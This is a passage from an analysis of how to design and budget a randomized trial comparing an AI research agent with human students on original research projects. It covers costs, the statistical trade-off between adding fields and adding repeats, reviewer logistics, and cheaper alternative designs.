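This leaves out computing hardware and the supervisors' time. At $100 an hour, 4,800 hours of teaching would cost $480,000, and paying the 480 students for 20 hours of class would add $192,000. Paying the 257 students who leave would add another $257,000 if each has worked for 50 hours. The total would then be about $3.8 million.

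The allowance for reviews is also low. A $50 review took an average of 52.5 minutes in the execution study, but thorough checking can take days. If 20 percent of the 960 papers pass the first review and two experts then each spend two days on every paper that passed, the extra checking costs another $614,000 at the same hourly rate.

A larger problem is that 100 hours is short for original research. The next table gives costs for longer human projects, with the cost of reviews unchanged. The annual costs of $60,000 for a student and $200,000 for a professor are assumptions, and real costs vary widely between countries.

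| Human project | Cost per person | Total with $3,000 model runs | Total with equal spending on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 hours at $20, plus bonus | $2,660 | $2.9 million | $2.7 million |
| One year (2,000 hours) at $20 an hour | $40,000 | $20.8 million | $38.6 million |
| One year, doctoral student | $60,000 | $30.4 million | $57.8 million |
| Three years, doctoral student | $180,000 | $88.0 million | $173.0 million |
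| One year, professor | $200,000 | $97.6 million | $192.2 million |

The third column would be a fair comparison only if the model could not make use of more money. The shadow evaluations don't show whether it could, since some agents left much of their budget unspent and another ran out early.

A company that spends millions of dollars on computing power for one mathematical problem could afford the short version. The year-long version is closer in cost to a large clinical trial and would need several funders.

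### Why fields matter more than repeats

If ecology questions are harder for everyone than chemistry questions, the difference mostly cancels out when the tester compares the model with the students, because both work in both fields. But the model's advantage over the students may also vary by field, and that variation doesn't cancel out. If the model is 15 points ahead in chemistry and 5 points behind in ecology, its average lead depends on which fields happen to be in the sample.

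The standard error of the average advantage is roughly

*SE* = √(*A*²/*F* + *W*²/(*F* × *n*))

Here *F* is the number of fields and *n* is the number of pairs in each. *A* is the standard deviation of the model's true advantage across fields, and *W*² is the variance that chance adds to the difference between the two results in a pair. More repeats increase *n*, which shrinks only the second term, so the tester has to add fields to shrink the first.

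The table assumes that both groups succeed in about 10 percent of trials (so *W*² is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18) and that *A* is 10 percentage points. It ignores differences between supervisors.

| Fields | Questions per combination | Trials per group | Supervisors | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 480 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 480 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 480 | 60 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 480 | 120 | 2.5 |
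| 10 | 400 | 48,000 | 30 | 3.2 |

Spreading the same number of trials over twenty fields instead of ten reduces the standard error more than running a hundred times as many trials in the original ten. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern in agent benchmarks, and project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

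With ten fields, the tester could conclude that the model has an advantage in research generally only if it led by more than 8 points. A lead of about 4 points would be enough for a conclusion about those ten fields alone, because the first term disappears. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population they come from. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

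The main reason not to use 40 fields is the supervision required. With one question per combination, each 20-hour course prepares only one student or one copy of the model, so teaching costs four times as much, or $1.9 million. The tester also has to find 120 willing supervisors, and reviewers in 40 fields. Twenty fields would be a good compromise if the money is available.

### Practical objections

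The tester should start with the students and choose the model last, because the most common objection to a long trial is that its results will be out of date. According to the guidelines for randomized trials, AI develops faster than such experiments can run, and Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to test newer models when they published. The students need months, but their results will still be useful years later. The 480 model trials can all run at once and finish within a week.

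Testing another model a year later would cost $1.5 million, about half as much as the original experiment. The students' papers have to stay unpublished until then, or the new model may have been trained on them. The developer may also have seen the questions during the first model's trials, so using some of the spare questions from the original pool would be worthwhile. Reviewers' standards may shift too, which the tester can check by having them regrade some of the old papers.

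Importance can take much longer to judge. *Nature* rejected Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's work on how modified RNA avoids an immune reaction, and two COVID-19 vaccines were based partly on that work about 15 years after it was published. The claim about success rates doesn't have to wait, because the panel rated the importance of each question in advance. That rating misses answers that turn out to matter for other reasons, so a second panel should assess the successful papers after three and ten years. At a success rate of 10 percent, there would be only about 48 successful papers from each group. Keeping their authorship secret for that long would be unfair to the students, who need publications for their careers, so they should be allowed to publish. The second panel should then get unsigned summaries of the results and what followed from them, though some members may still recognize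 the work.

In biology, failed experiments are expensive and slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that getting approval for human participants, running the experiments and interpreting the results can take weeks to months. Large trials are rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous science, including three laboratory studies with 8, 10 and 153 participants.

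If each laboratory project used $20,000 of materials and technicians' time, 288 trials in three such fields would cost $5.8 million, twice the basic budget. The tester can reduce this to $1.4 million by using one question per combination in those fields instead of four. Under the assumptions in the table, this raises the standard error only from 3.7 to 4.1 points, which weakens the claim much less than dropping the fields would.

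Finding enough expert reviewers may be harder than finding the money. The 58 reviewers in the execution study wrote about three reviews each, and at that rate 3,840 reviews would take more than 1,200 reviewers. Reviewing in two stages would reduce the number of reviews to about 2,300, if two experts read every paper and two more read only the 20 percent that either of the first two considers promising. The first stage will eliminate some papers that deserved to pass, but this affects both groups.

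### Cheaper designs

Most testers can't afford the full experiment. Smaller designs are still useful if the claim shrinks with them.

| Design | Approximate cost | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Five unfiltered runs on a laptop, judged by AI reviewers | Very low | The agent can complete a paper without research advice |
| Two shadow evaluations | $6,000, plus computing and experts' time | How an agent succeeds or fails on those two questions |
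| 60 model trials, six in each of ten fields | $192,000 | The existence claim after one success, or a success rate below 5% after none |
| 120 pairs in ten fields, one teaching method | $727,000 | A large advantage over students in those fields, such as 16% against 5% |
| 480 model trials in ten fields, no human group | $1.5 million | The model's success rate, and large differences between teaching methods |
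| 480 pairs in mathematics, with a proof checker | $2.7 million | A comparison with students in mathematics only |

The first two rows are experiments that have already been run, one by Fujimura and one by Kirgis and colleagues. Fujimura's agent had 12 hours to produce a draft and $20 to spend on criticism from another model, so almost anyone could repeat his experiment many times. But it had only AI reviewers and no human group, so even a thousand runs could not establish how often the agent does good research.

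Leaving out the human group saves nearly half the money, but the tester then has only historical success rates for comparison. Restricting the test to mathematics saves very little, because reviews are a small part of the budget, but it avoids arguments about whether the results are correct.

The tester should run the 60 model trials first. If all of them fail, the model probably succeeds less than 5 percent of the time under these conditions, and the tester can wait for a better model before paying 480 students. If several succeed, the tester can use the rough success rate to calculate how many pairs the full experiment needs. The full experiment should then use new questions, since the decision to run it depended on how the model did on the first 60.
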